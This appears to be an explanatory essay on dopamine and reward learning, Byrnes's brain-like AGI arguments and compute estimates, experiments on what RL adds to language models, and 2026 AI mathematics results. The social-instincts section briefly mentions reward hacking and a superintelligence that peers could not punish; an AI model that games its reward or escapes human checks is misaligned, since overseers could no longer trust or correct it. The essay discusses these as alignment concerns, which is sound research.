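To test whether dopamine causes learning, which recordings alone can't show, researchers use light to switch on dopamine neurons in genetically modified mice. A 2023 review, *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, reports that mice learn to press a lever for this stimulation, and that some keep pressing even when they also get a shock to the feet. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which mice learned by trial and error which choices earned the stimulation. Neurons in the striatum, which receives much of the brain's dopamine,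 came to represent the value of each action.

In the standard theory, all dopamine neurons compare the reward with the same average expectation, but AI research later suggested a refinement. Distributional RL, which AI researchers had found could double the performance of some systems, uses many predictions, from pessimistic to optimistic. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A predictor that reacts three times as strongly to rewards above its prediction as to rewards below it settles at 7.5, and one with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. A reward of 5 would then be lower than the first prediction and higher than the second.

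Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for this in recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid at random. At 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 dopamine neurons fired significantly above their normal rate and 10 fired significantly below it. In a second task, a smell signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a reward. Ten of 31 neurons responded optimistically to the 50% smell and nine responded pessimistically, while chance would produce about three such neurons in total. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports the same kind of diversity in the anterior cingulate cortex of macaques, so the diversity isn't limited to dopamine cells.

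### Disputes about what dopamine signals

Since 2022, a group at the University of California, San Francisco, has argued that dopamine doesn't signal a prediction error. TD learning estimates how much juice will follow the light. In the group's model, ANCCR, the brain estimates how likely it is that a light came before the juice. The two estimates can differ widely. If juice follows all ten flashes of a light but also arrives 30 times without one, the chance of juice after a flash is 100%, but the chance that a flash came before the juice is 25%. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026), dopamine in this model marks a probable cause of reward.

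The group's most striking result so far is that mice took about as long to learn when trials were ten times further apart. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) played thirsty mice a short tone and then gave them sugar water, with 60 seconds between trials for some mice and 600 for others. The researchers counted a mouse as having learned once it reliably licked at the tone, before the sugar water came. This took 94 trials on average with the short wait and 8.8 with the long one, or about an hour and a half in both cases. Dopamine release in response to the tone appeared after 36 trials and 3.6 trials respectively.

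In standard TD models, more pairings in the same time produce more learning. Making the size of each update proportional to the wait could fix these models, but TD theory doesn't predict that rule, while ANCCR does.

Other evidence favours the older view. Qian and colleagues gave mice extra rewards, some without warning and some after a second cue. Both kinds reduce the share of rewards that follow the original cue, so a backward-looking learner's response to that cue should weaken equally in both cases. But the unannounced rewards weakened the response more. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, published in January 2026, replies that mice may treat two cues for the same reward as one, which would protect the original association.

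Both sides of this unresolved dispute think that dopamine helps animals learn from reward, but they disagree about the algorithm. The experiments also provide little evidence about how a brain acquires most of its knowledge. In Byrnes's own account, the cortex builds its model of the world by predicting upcoming sensory input, so the brain learns from both prediction and reward, as language models now do. However, a brain learns in both ways throughout life, while a language model usually stops learning when its developers release it.

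### A cortex that learns from scratch

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, a post he most recently updated in January 2026. He thinks the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, which make up more than 90% of the brain's volume, learn from scratch. Like a neural network with random weights, they produce output that is no more useful than random output until experience shapes it. Genes provide the learning rules and the large-scale wiring. The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. It controls reflexes and supplies the rewards, such as negative reward for pain and positive reward for eating when hungry.

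He gives several kinds of evidence:

- **Newborns.** Some researchers think the cortex doesn't yet control movements of the eyes, face or limbs at birth. Experiments on newborns are hard to interpret, though. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether newborns copy an adult who sticks out their tongue, since flashing lights and bursts of music also make them do it.
- **Uniformity.** The areas of cortex that handle vision, language and planning have a similar structure. This makes sense if one learning algorithm picks up different skills from different inputs.
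- **Random wiring.** The cerebellum has about 50 billion tiny cells that mix incoming signals, and a genome of less than one gigabyte could hardly specify every connection. Genetically identical fruit flies wire up similar cells differently. If the mixing is random, later stages have to learn what the results mean.

Byrnes says that most of his confidence comes from having assumed the hypothesis for years and repeatedly found good explanations for other facts. This experience is naturally more persuasive to him than to others.

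Maps of the cell types in the mouse brain provide better support. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum mostly repeat a small set of cell types, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many specialised ones. We would expect this pattern if evolution enlarged a general learning system by copying it and added drives one at a time. The maps are independent evidence, but the interpretation isn't, because Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring it. Similar cells can also do different jobs, just as chips built from the same transistors can.

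In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models don't have it. The brain's design has to fit in the genome, and it changed fairly little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet it was enough to produce science and rockets. Byrnes likens brain-like AGI to familiar RL designs, but he explains in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* that he expects it to differ from any known algorithm. Existing simulations of the cortex are toy models, so he thinks the most important discovery is still to come.

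### How much computing power it would need

Byrnes expects the missing algorithm to need little hardware. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that, after a few years of work on efficiency, a single gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AGI at human speed. The AGI he had in mind could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann.

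His estimate starts from a report by Joe Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on between 0.1 and 1 signals per second. Allowing one arithmetic operation per signal gives at most 10¹⁴ operations per second, about what the card can do. Carlsmith had allowed up to 100 operations per signal. Byrnes thinks even one is generous, because engineers would write the brain's algorithm directly in software and wouldn't have to imitate its cells. Imitating them would be inefficient in the same way that simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor is a very slow way to multiply two numbers. He guesses that writing the algorithm directly reduces the computation needed by a factor of about 100, but says he isn't justifying that number.

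Training would also take little compute. Twenty years of brain activity at 10¹⁴ operations per second comes to about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly 300 times fewer than OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Byrnes estimates 1,000 times fewer. He expects training to take a couple of weeks on a handful of data-centre chips.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists other estimates, including one by Drexler of under 10¹⁵ operations per second and others by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom of 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵. The higher numbers are for emulating a brain at different levels of detail. Byrnes thinks engineers can avoid emulation, so these numbers don't refute him. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objects more directly that the card reaches its top speed only on dense blocks of multiplication. At any moment most synapses are silent, and graphics cards handle such scattered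 work badly.

Memory is also a problem. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of information, but he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory. Byrnes kept his 75% estimate anyway. He thinks the most likely way for him to be badly wrong is that researchers miss one of the brain's important tricks and make up for it with much more computing power. It is plausible that AI companies are already doing this.

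### What evolution and culture contributed

Many scientists think a newborn's cortex already contains a lot. Byrnes lists the psychologists Steven Pinker and Joshua Tenenbaum among those who would reject learning from scratch, because they believe in innate mental modules. Others speak of "evolutionary pretraining", comparing a newborn to GPT-3 after its training run.

The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, or under one bit for every 10,000 synapses in the brain. It can't contain a trained network's weights, so the comparison with GPT-3 can't be literally true. But a short set of genetic rules can still build a useful circuit, as in spiders, which can spin their first web without being taught.

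Evolution may also have improved the learning algorithm itself by testing variations over millions of lifetimes. If so, producing an adult mind took far more computation than twenty years of brain activity. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster, estimated in 2020 that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹ operations. Engineers wouldn't have to repeat that search, because they can choose what to try instead of relying on blind variation. Byrnes thinks a small team could find the remaining details by trial and error, or copy them from the neuroscience literature. But if the algorithm depends on hundreds of delicate settings, finding them could take a lot of computing power, even if the finished program needed little to run.

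Another doubt is that the powerful algorithm may be a whole society that accumulates and copies ideas, rather than an individual brain. No individual invented rockets, and a child raised without other people wouldn't even invent algebra. Byrnes replies that societies are made of brains, so a large group of brain-like AIs could do whatever human societies have done, and he counts such a group as an AGI. He also mentions Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created without being taught a language with grammar. A language model trained on no grammatical text wouldn't create such a language.

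This evidence is a good argument against the view that human intelligence is only imitation, but it gives weaker support to the idea of a sudden breakthrough on one computer. The sign language came from a community of children, and people with modern brains lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. So the core of intelligence can exist for a very long time without producing much technology. An AI could shorten the time this takes by reading everything humans have written and running as many fast copies, but it might still need time and experiments to discover things it hadn't read.

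### Which design engineers reach first

The brain shows that at least one design for general intelligence works, but other designs may work too, and engineers may find one of them first. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but people achieved it with propellers and fixed wings. The brain also evolved to run on about 20 watts and learn from one lifetime of experience. Companies with data centres and vast amounts of internet text work under different constraints, which suit language models well.

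One objection is that if a much better algorithm existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes answered in 2025 that valuable ideas can go undiscovered for a long time, noting that the Riemann hypothesis remained unproved despite a million-dollar prize. Another objection is that language models will find the new paradigm themselves. Byrnes expects them to help only as ordinary research tools, like Google.

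A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* accepts that a new paradigm may arrive but disputes that it would be sudden. Byrnes had compared brain-like AGI to AlphaZero, which needs little more to become superhuman once it reaches human level. The commenter estimates that going from a skilled human's level at Go to far beyond the best human took 30 to 300 times as much computing power. Early versions of a brain-like system would probably also be inefficient, so they would do something impressive on a large cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also make early versions more useful by having them imitate a great deal of human text, even though brains don't learn that way.

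Byrnes argues that this would happen only if something specific slowed progress down, and he can't see what that would be. Once people understand the brain in outline, he expects researchers to fill in the details quickly from some 100,000 neuroscience papers. The commenter suggests that making the system efficient could be slow, as it took years of work for language models even though a 30-page guide could explain the main ideas. The commenter's argument is stronger, since most technologies start out expensive and bad. If the commenter is right, the first brain-like AGI may well be partly a language model.

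### Social instincts

If humans are reward learners and most of them aren't ruthless, then learning from reward doesn't have to produce a ruthless agent. Byrnes agrees, and in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* he traces friendship and a sense of justice to small groups of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem, the same regions that produce hunger and pain. Researchers have found such groups in rodents for parenting, sociability and aggression. Planning ability doesn't supply these motives by itself. A copy of MuZero whose reward was always zero would act at random forever and never develop a desire for justice.

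The programmers of a brain-like AGI would have to write its reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that makes an agent care about people. Humans show that such a function exists, which is somewhat encouraging, but they are an imperfect example. People exploit their own rewards, as when they eat refined sugar, which Chen and Macosko compare to reward hacking. Most people also live among others who are about as powerful as they are and can punish them, and a superintelligence might not.

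If human decency comes mostly from upbringing and culture rather than innate drives, developers might be able to teach an AI to behave well without copying the hypothalamus. If Chen and Macosko are right, the brain's drives are complicated and its learning algorithm is simple, so engineers could discover how to build an intelligent system long before they know how to make it kind.

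## Experiments on what reward training adds to a language model

Language models, like brains, now learn from both prediction and reward. Researchers can compare a language model before and after its reward training, which they can't do with a brain. If that training creates new abilities, developers who add more of it are building systems more like the RL agents of the 2010s. If it only brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, their systems remain mostly imitators, as Byrnes maintains.

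### DeepSeek's experiment with reward alone

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known test, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without supervised fine-tuning. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding. A program rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags, but did not assess the reasoning itself.

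The model's average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer. Words that suggest second thoughts, such as "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as common, and "wait" was almost absent early on but frequent after step 8,000. Some of these changes depended on the engineers' decision to double the maximum answer length at step 8,200, when both the score and the length of answers jumped.

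DeepSeek also tested a version called Dev1, which it made by fine-tuning the same pretrained model on a few thousand examples of long reasoning, without RL. The final R1 went through both fine-tuning and RL twice.

| Test | R1-Zero (reward only) | Dev1 (imitation only) | R1 (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
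| Codeforces, share of human programmers beaten | 80.4% | 84.5% | 96.3% |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general helpfulness | 24.7% | 50.1% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero matched the final model at mathematics but was a much worse assistant, and nothing in its reward had encouraged it to be a good one. Dev1 scored 59.0% on AIME, largely by imitating a few thousand examples. DeepSeek made those examples by rewriting R1-Zero's answers in a more readable style, so Dev1's score also reflects the reward training that had shaped those answers.

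DeepSeek's explanation is that the pretrained model could already produce plausible attempts, and RL selected the good ones. The pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and some web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek had earlier tried the same method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but their answers got longer and more repetitive, and their AIME scores did not improve.

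That account is complicated by a separate run, in which DeepSeek used RL to train Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1. Its original training data can't have included transcripts from reasoning models, because none existed yet. After about 10,000 steps of RL, the model scored 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own chat version. So reward can produce this style of reasoning in a model that was never trained on o1's output, although this one had been trained on plenty of ordinary human mathematics.

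### Counting the problems a model can ever solve

A higher average score could mean that a model solves new problems, or that it solves the same ones more reliably. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

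In a hypothetical test of ten problems, a base model, meaning one before RL, solves each problem on 5% of attempts. An RL-trained model solves seven of them on 90% of attempts and never solves the other three.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |

In this example, RL has made the model more reliable but narrower, without adding any new abilities. The trained model is far better for anyone who wants one answer, but the base model solves more problems if it gets 24 attempts and someone can recognise the right answer.

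In practice researchers don't know p. They generate n answers, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This estimate is the chance that k answers chosen at random from the n include a correct one.

Results at large values of k need careful interpretation because correct answers can occur by chance. Every answer on AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. With enough attempts, even random typing would eventually produce a proof. A claim that the base model can solve a problem is therefore meaningful only if it states the number of attempts.

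### Evidence that RL narrows what a model can do

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the pattern of the ten-problem example in real models. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with versions trained by RL with verifiable rewards. The trained versions solved more problems in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning when given a single attempt at each. The untrained models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On a science and mathematics test called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts per problem.

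They also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training on 2,000 competition problems, with 821 similar problems held back:

| RL steps | Training problems, k = 1 | Training problems, k = 256 | New problems, k = 1 | New problems, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

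Yue and colleagues emphasise that scores in the k = 256 columns fall slowly while the single-attempt scores rise. After step 150, the single-attempt score rose by another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps cover the training set about 29 times, whereas R1-Zero was trained on each of its problems 1.6 times on average. Some of the narrowing may come from repeatedly training a small model on too few problems. At step 150, three of the six RL algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried were slightly ahead of the base model on new problems at k = 256.

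The lists of solved problems are harder to dismiss. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On part of a coding test, the trained model solved 20 problems, 19 of which its base model had also solved.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's mathematics scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For most of these problems, they found at least one valid solution. Such checking is difficult, though. One of the two base-model answers they print as correct, to a problem about the possessions of 900 townspeople, contains two mistakes that cancel. The model writes 1,924 where the sum is 2,024, and 805 where it should have 905, but still reaches the right answer of 73. The coding results show the same pattern and don't have this problem,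 since a program that passes all its tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers, did raise the whole curve above the base model's. DeepSeek's results were consistent with this. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on AIME when trained on R1's answers, and 47.0% when trained instead with more than 10,000 steps of RL. So for models of this size, distillation was the better way to gain new abilities, if a stronger model was available.

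### Getting similar gains without RL

If RL mostly makes good answers more frequent, it should be possible to find those answers without RL. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) looks for a way to do so by raising the probability of each whole text to the fourth power. This is similar to the earlier example of a model training on its own output, where squaring the probabilities of two answers turned 60% into 69%.

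This differs from the usual way of making a model's output less random, which is to lower the "temperature" so that each token is more likely to be the most probable one. Suppose a model has three possible answers, one beginning with A that has a 40% probability and two beginning with B that have 30% each. Lowering the temperature to a quarter makes the model start with B about 84% of the time, because B is the more likely first token. Raising the probabilities of whole answers to the fourth power and rescaling them makes it start with A about 61% of the time, because the most likely single answer begins with A.

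Nobody can list every possible text, so the method approximates this by rewriting. The model writes 192 tokens, picks a random point and writes a new version from there. A rule based on how probable the base model finds each version decides which to keep. After ten rounds, it moves on to the next 192 tokens. The method uses no reward and never sees a correct answer, but it generates nearly nine times as many tokens. These are the single-answer scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

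| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (coding) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RL on mathematics problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Lowering the base model's sampling temperature closes two-thirds of the gap between it and the RL-trained model on MATH500, so a good part of RL's apparent gain comes from comparing it with a badly configured base model. Karan and Du's method closes 87% of the gap and also avoids the narrowing at large k.

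But the RL in this comparison is fairly weak. On another model, Phi-3.5-mini, it raised the MATH500 score only from 40.0% to 40.6% and lowered the coding score from 21.3% to 13.4%. Beating it is therefore little evidence that sampling can match RL done well. Nobody has shown that a sampling method can raise a model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%, as RL did for R1-Zero.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, sorted the sentences of reasoning models into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that pushes the model towards that behaviour. They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and, wherever the two models disagree about the next token, the reasoning model's activity determines which push to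 apply.

For four models trained purely by RL, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the improvement over the base model while steering only 5–12% of the tokens. For four models trained to imitate R1, it recovered 11%. Steering in random directions gave worse results than not steering at all. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use methods it already has, while imitation teaches new ones.

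The 76% is an average, and results varied between tests. For the two larger RL-trained models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the hybrid recovered around 90% of the gain on easy school mathematics but only 49–60% on the two harder tests. The rest of the gain might come from new methods, or from old ones that a dozen directions are too crude to trigger. The hybrid also uses the trained model throughout, so it still depends on RL for whatever RL taught about timing.

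Learning when to use a skill also seems too important to treat as a minor addition. A chess beginner knows every legal move and differs from a grandmaster almost entirely in knowing when to play each one. If RL teaches a language model when to check its work, backtrack or change plan, it is doing the same job it does in any other agent, using skills the model learned in pretraining.

### Experiments in which RL goes further

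The main reply to Yue and colleagues was *ProRL* (short for prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 paper from NVIDIA. The researchers suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and used too narrow a range of problems, so they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original failed however many attempts it got. The gains were largest where the original had been weakest. On some mathematics tests, where the original was already strong, scores over many attempts fell, as Yue and colleagues had found.

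ProRL started with a model that had already been trained to imitate R1. Its results therefore show what RL adds after both pretraining and imitation, which is how most companies use it, but not what RL can do from pretraining alone.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) suggests why the two sides got different results. Its experiments use artificial problems and models trained from scratch, so the researchers know exactly what pretraining contained. RL improved pass@128 when pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL problems were at the edge of the model's ability. RL on problems that were too easy only made the model more reliable.

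A model also learns nothing from problems that are too hard, because an algorithm that compares answers within a group needs at least one correct answer. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of containing a correct one. One remedy is a curriculum, in which the problems get harder as the model improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model, contradicting Yue and colleagues' conclusion.

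Another possibility is that RL creates new abilities by combining old ones. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested this with operations on lists and other simple data structures. A single-step task might be to insert 4 at a given position in the list [1, 2, 3]. A combined task might be to insert 4, delete the first number, insert 5 at another position, and give the final list. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single-step tasks and another on combined tasks, using the same number of RL training steps and the same all-or-nothing reward.

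Training on combined tasks improved performance on both those tasks and single steps, while training on single steps barely helped with combined tasks. The difference was greatest when a task had several branches whose results the model had to combine at the end. On those tasks, every version of the model was nearly perfect at the separate steps, but the one trained only on single steps soon fell to almost zero on the whole task as the problems got longer. He and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues that also found RL could teach models to nest one function inside another.

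They also compared RL with imitation, using worked solutions generated by a program. Both models had practised the same skills, but the imitating model did much worse on problems longer than those it had trained on, while the RL model held up better. Pass@k experiments on fixed tests can easily miss this advantage of RL in generalising beyond the training data.

Whether combining skills counts as creating an ability is partly a matter of definition. Suppose a task takes 50 steps in a row and a base model gets each step right half the time. Its chance of completing the task is about one in 10¹⁵, so we would not expect to see a success at any realistic value of k. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 99%, the chance of completing the task becomes 61%. It is true both that the base model could already do every step and that the trained model does something the base model would never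 do. The second description is more useful for predicting what AI agents will accomplish.

The trained model couldn't have learned this from the 50-step task, because it would never have received a reward. It would have to start with tasks of about five steps, where a group of 16 answers has about a 40% chance of containing a success, and work up to longer ones. A negative result from training on one fixed set of problems therefore doesn't show what a model could learn from a well-planned sequence of problems.

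### How the gains grow with computing power

Pretraining improves a model's predictions by a fairly steady proportion each time developers multiply the computing power. RL seems to behave differently. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. (A GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour.) It finds that performance follows an S-shaped curve:

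R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before RL, C is the computing power used for RL, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the computing power needed for half the possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is.

Suppose a model starts with a pass rate of 30%, its ceiling is 60% and B is 1. The pass rate is 45% when the computing power C reaches C_mid, 57.3% at ten times C_mid and 59.7% at a hundred times C_mid, so the last 90% of the computing power adds 2.4 percentage points.

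Developers can fit the curve early in a run and use it to predict the rest. In the largest test, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for 100,000 GPU-hours, and its performance stayed close to the prediction. Many debated choices, such as how to average the loss, mostly affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling, while model size affected the ceiling itself. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the RL computing power.

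This supports the view that pretraining limits what RL can achieve, but less strongly than it seems. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so its curve has to flatten eventually. The ceiling is also specific to the set of problems used, so developers who keep adding harder problems and new environments, as DeepSeek did for V4.1-Flash, are in effect starting new curves.

### How much a reward can teach

The philosopher Toby Ord has given a more basic reason to expect RL to be slow. A pass-or-fail reward often carries much less than its maximum of one bit per episode, meaning per complete attempt at a task. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result is

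H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail reward provides an average of one bit of information per attempt when the agent succeeds 50% of the time. This falls to 0.47 bits at a 10% success rate and about 0.08 bits at 1%, because an expected failure provides very little information. Longer tasks spread this information over more tokens, so an agent that writes 100,000 tokens and succeeds 1% of the time gets less than a millionth of a bit per token.

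R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during training. The verdicts on those answers contained at most 5.3 million bits, or under 0.7 megabytes, while its base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. By these numbers, R1-Zero can't have learned much *knowledge* from the verdicts. Consistent with this, Venhoff and colleagues cite a finding that very small add-ons, which change each part of a network in only one direction, recovered 73–90% of the reasoning performance that fuller training gives.

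But a training signal that carries little information can still teach a new ability. AlphaZero also learned from results, and a win, draw or loss carries at most 1.6 bits. The results of its 44 million games of chess against itself came to less than 9 megabytes in total, yet it went from random moves to beating the best chess program. Its network started out random, so RL can't have merely brought out an ability that was already there.

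AlphaZero's search gave its network a detailed target to copy at every move, which R1-Zero lacked. DeepSeek tried a similar method for R1, using a value function to guide a search through partial answers, but gave up. There are far more possible continuations of a sentence than of a chess game, and DeepSeek couldn't train a value function accurate enough to keep improving the model. If someone gets this method to work, language models could learn much more from each problem, and they would also be built much more like the classic RL agent.

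### What small open models can show about frontier systems

Most of these experiments used models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and a modest amount of RL. They show that the first few hundred steps of RL mostly make existing abilities more reliable, at least in mathematics and short coding problems. They can't show what RL would eventually do in a model many times larger whose developers use as much computing power for RL as for pretraining.

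The heavy reliance on Qwen models is a particular weakness. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH500 by about 21 points with random rewards and 29 with correct ones. Other families, such as Llama, often gained nothing from such rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of that gain must have come from something already in the Qwen model. An experiment on Qwen is therefore likely to make RL look like elicitation, even if RL does something different in other models. Yue and colleagues did include one Llama model, which showed the same crossing curves.

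Base models have also changed. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that goes through a reasoning stage but is still called a base model. Its developers judge it by pass@k, which measures whether it solves a problem at least once in many attempts. They report that other recent base models, including one from Qwen and one from NVIDIA, can also solve difficult tasks without any examples, though not often. If developers pretrain on reasoning transcripts, some of them from RL-trained models, an ability that RL created in one generation of models will look like a product of pretraining in the next.

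Frontier companies also rarely use RL alone. In Venhoff and colleagues' study, the model most like a commercial one is QwQ-32B, which learned from examples of reasoning and then from reward. The hybrid recovered only about 20% of QwQ-32B's improvement, close to the result for pure imitation. QwQ-32B's training did more than teach timing, but the experiment can't separate the effects of the examples from those of the reward.

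Nearly all the tests involve a single answer to a self-contained question. Yue and colleagues suggest that RL may discover more when a model acts over many turns and sees the consequences, as coding agents do. Frontier systems have since produced mathematics that no human had written down, which shows that they can do more than recall, but not which stage of training made this possible. To identify the stage, researchers would need a frontier model from just before its RL began and enough computing power to give it thousands of attempts at each problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't released such a model.

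## Whether language-model agents go beyond what humans have written

Byrnes thinks language models get almost all of their ability by imitating people. If so, the simplest prediction is that they will stall near the limit of what people have already written. But language-model systems solved many famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, so they haven't stalled there in every field. How much this counts against Byrnes's view depends on where the ideas in the proofs came from and how much other work resembles mathematics.

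### Where the proofs came from

| Result | System | Human steering | Main ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance problem, May | Internal OpenAI model | Little reported | Known tools from a distant field |
| Navier–Stokes, September | About 10,000 agents running an internal OpenAI model | OpenAI chose the problem; the rest is disputed | Origin disputed |
| Unique Games Conjecture, October | Internal OpenAI model | Probably little beyond choosing the problem | A new error-correcting code |
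| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, November | Internal Claude model in a startup's software | Not public | Experts can follow them |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge | Extensive | An old method, extended in a new way |

OpenAI, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, describes the system behind its October results only as an "internal frontier model". Without details of the training, the best evidence is the proofs themselves and how much help people gave the system.

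In 1946, Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model found arrangements with more such pairs than he had thought possible. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and human mathematicians substantially improved its result within weeks. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, said the model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but he thought no human deserved credit for the solution itself.

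The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, along with a version in Lean. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, or about a century of work for a single agent.

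The announcement also started a dispute, covered in *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026). Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster were working on a rival proof, and Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about it. OpenAI denies having seen their work. If the main idea came from Alpöge and Buckmaster, the agents carried out a human plan, which is impressive but much weaker evidence of invention.

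### One prompt, 372 problems

On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 math problems. It reported full solutions to 63% of them and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved around 6% of them. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the average cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result.

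The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which can be explained using a map. Every town on the map needs a colour, and every road has a rule that allows exactly one colour at one end for each colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find by trying each colour for one town and following the roads to work out the rest. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that if the best colouring obeys only 99% of the rules and enough colours are available, even finding a colouring that obeys 1% of them is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to exist.

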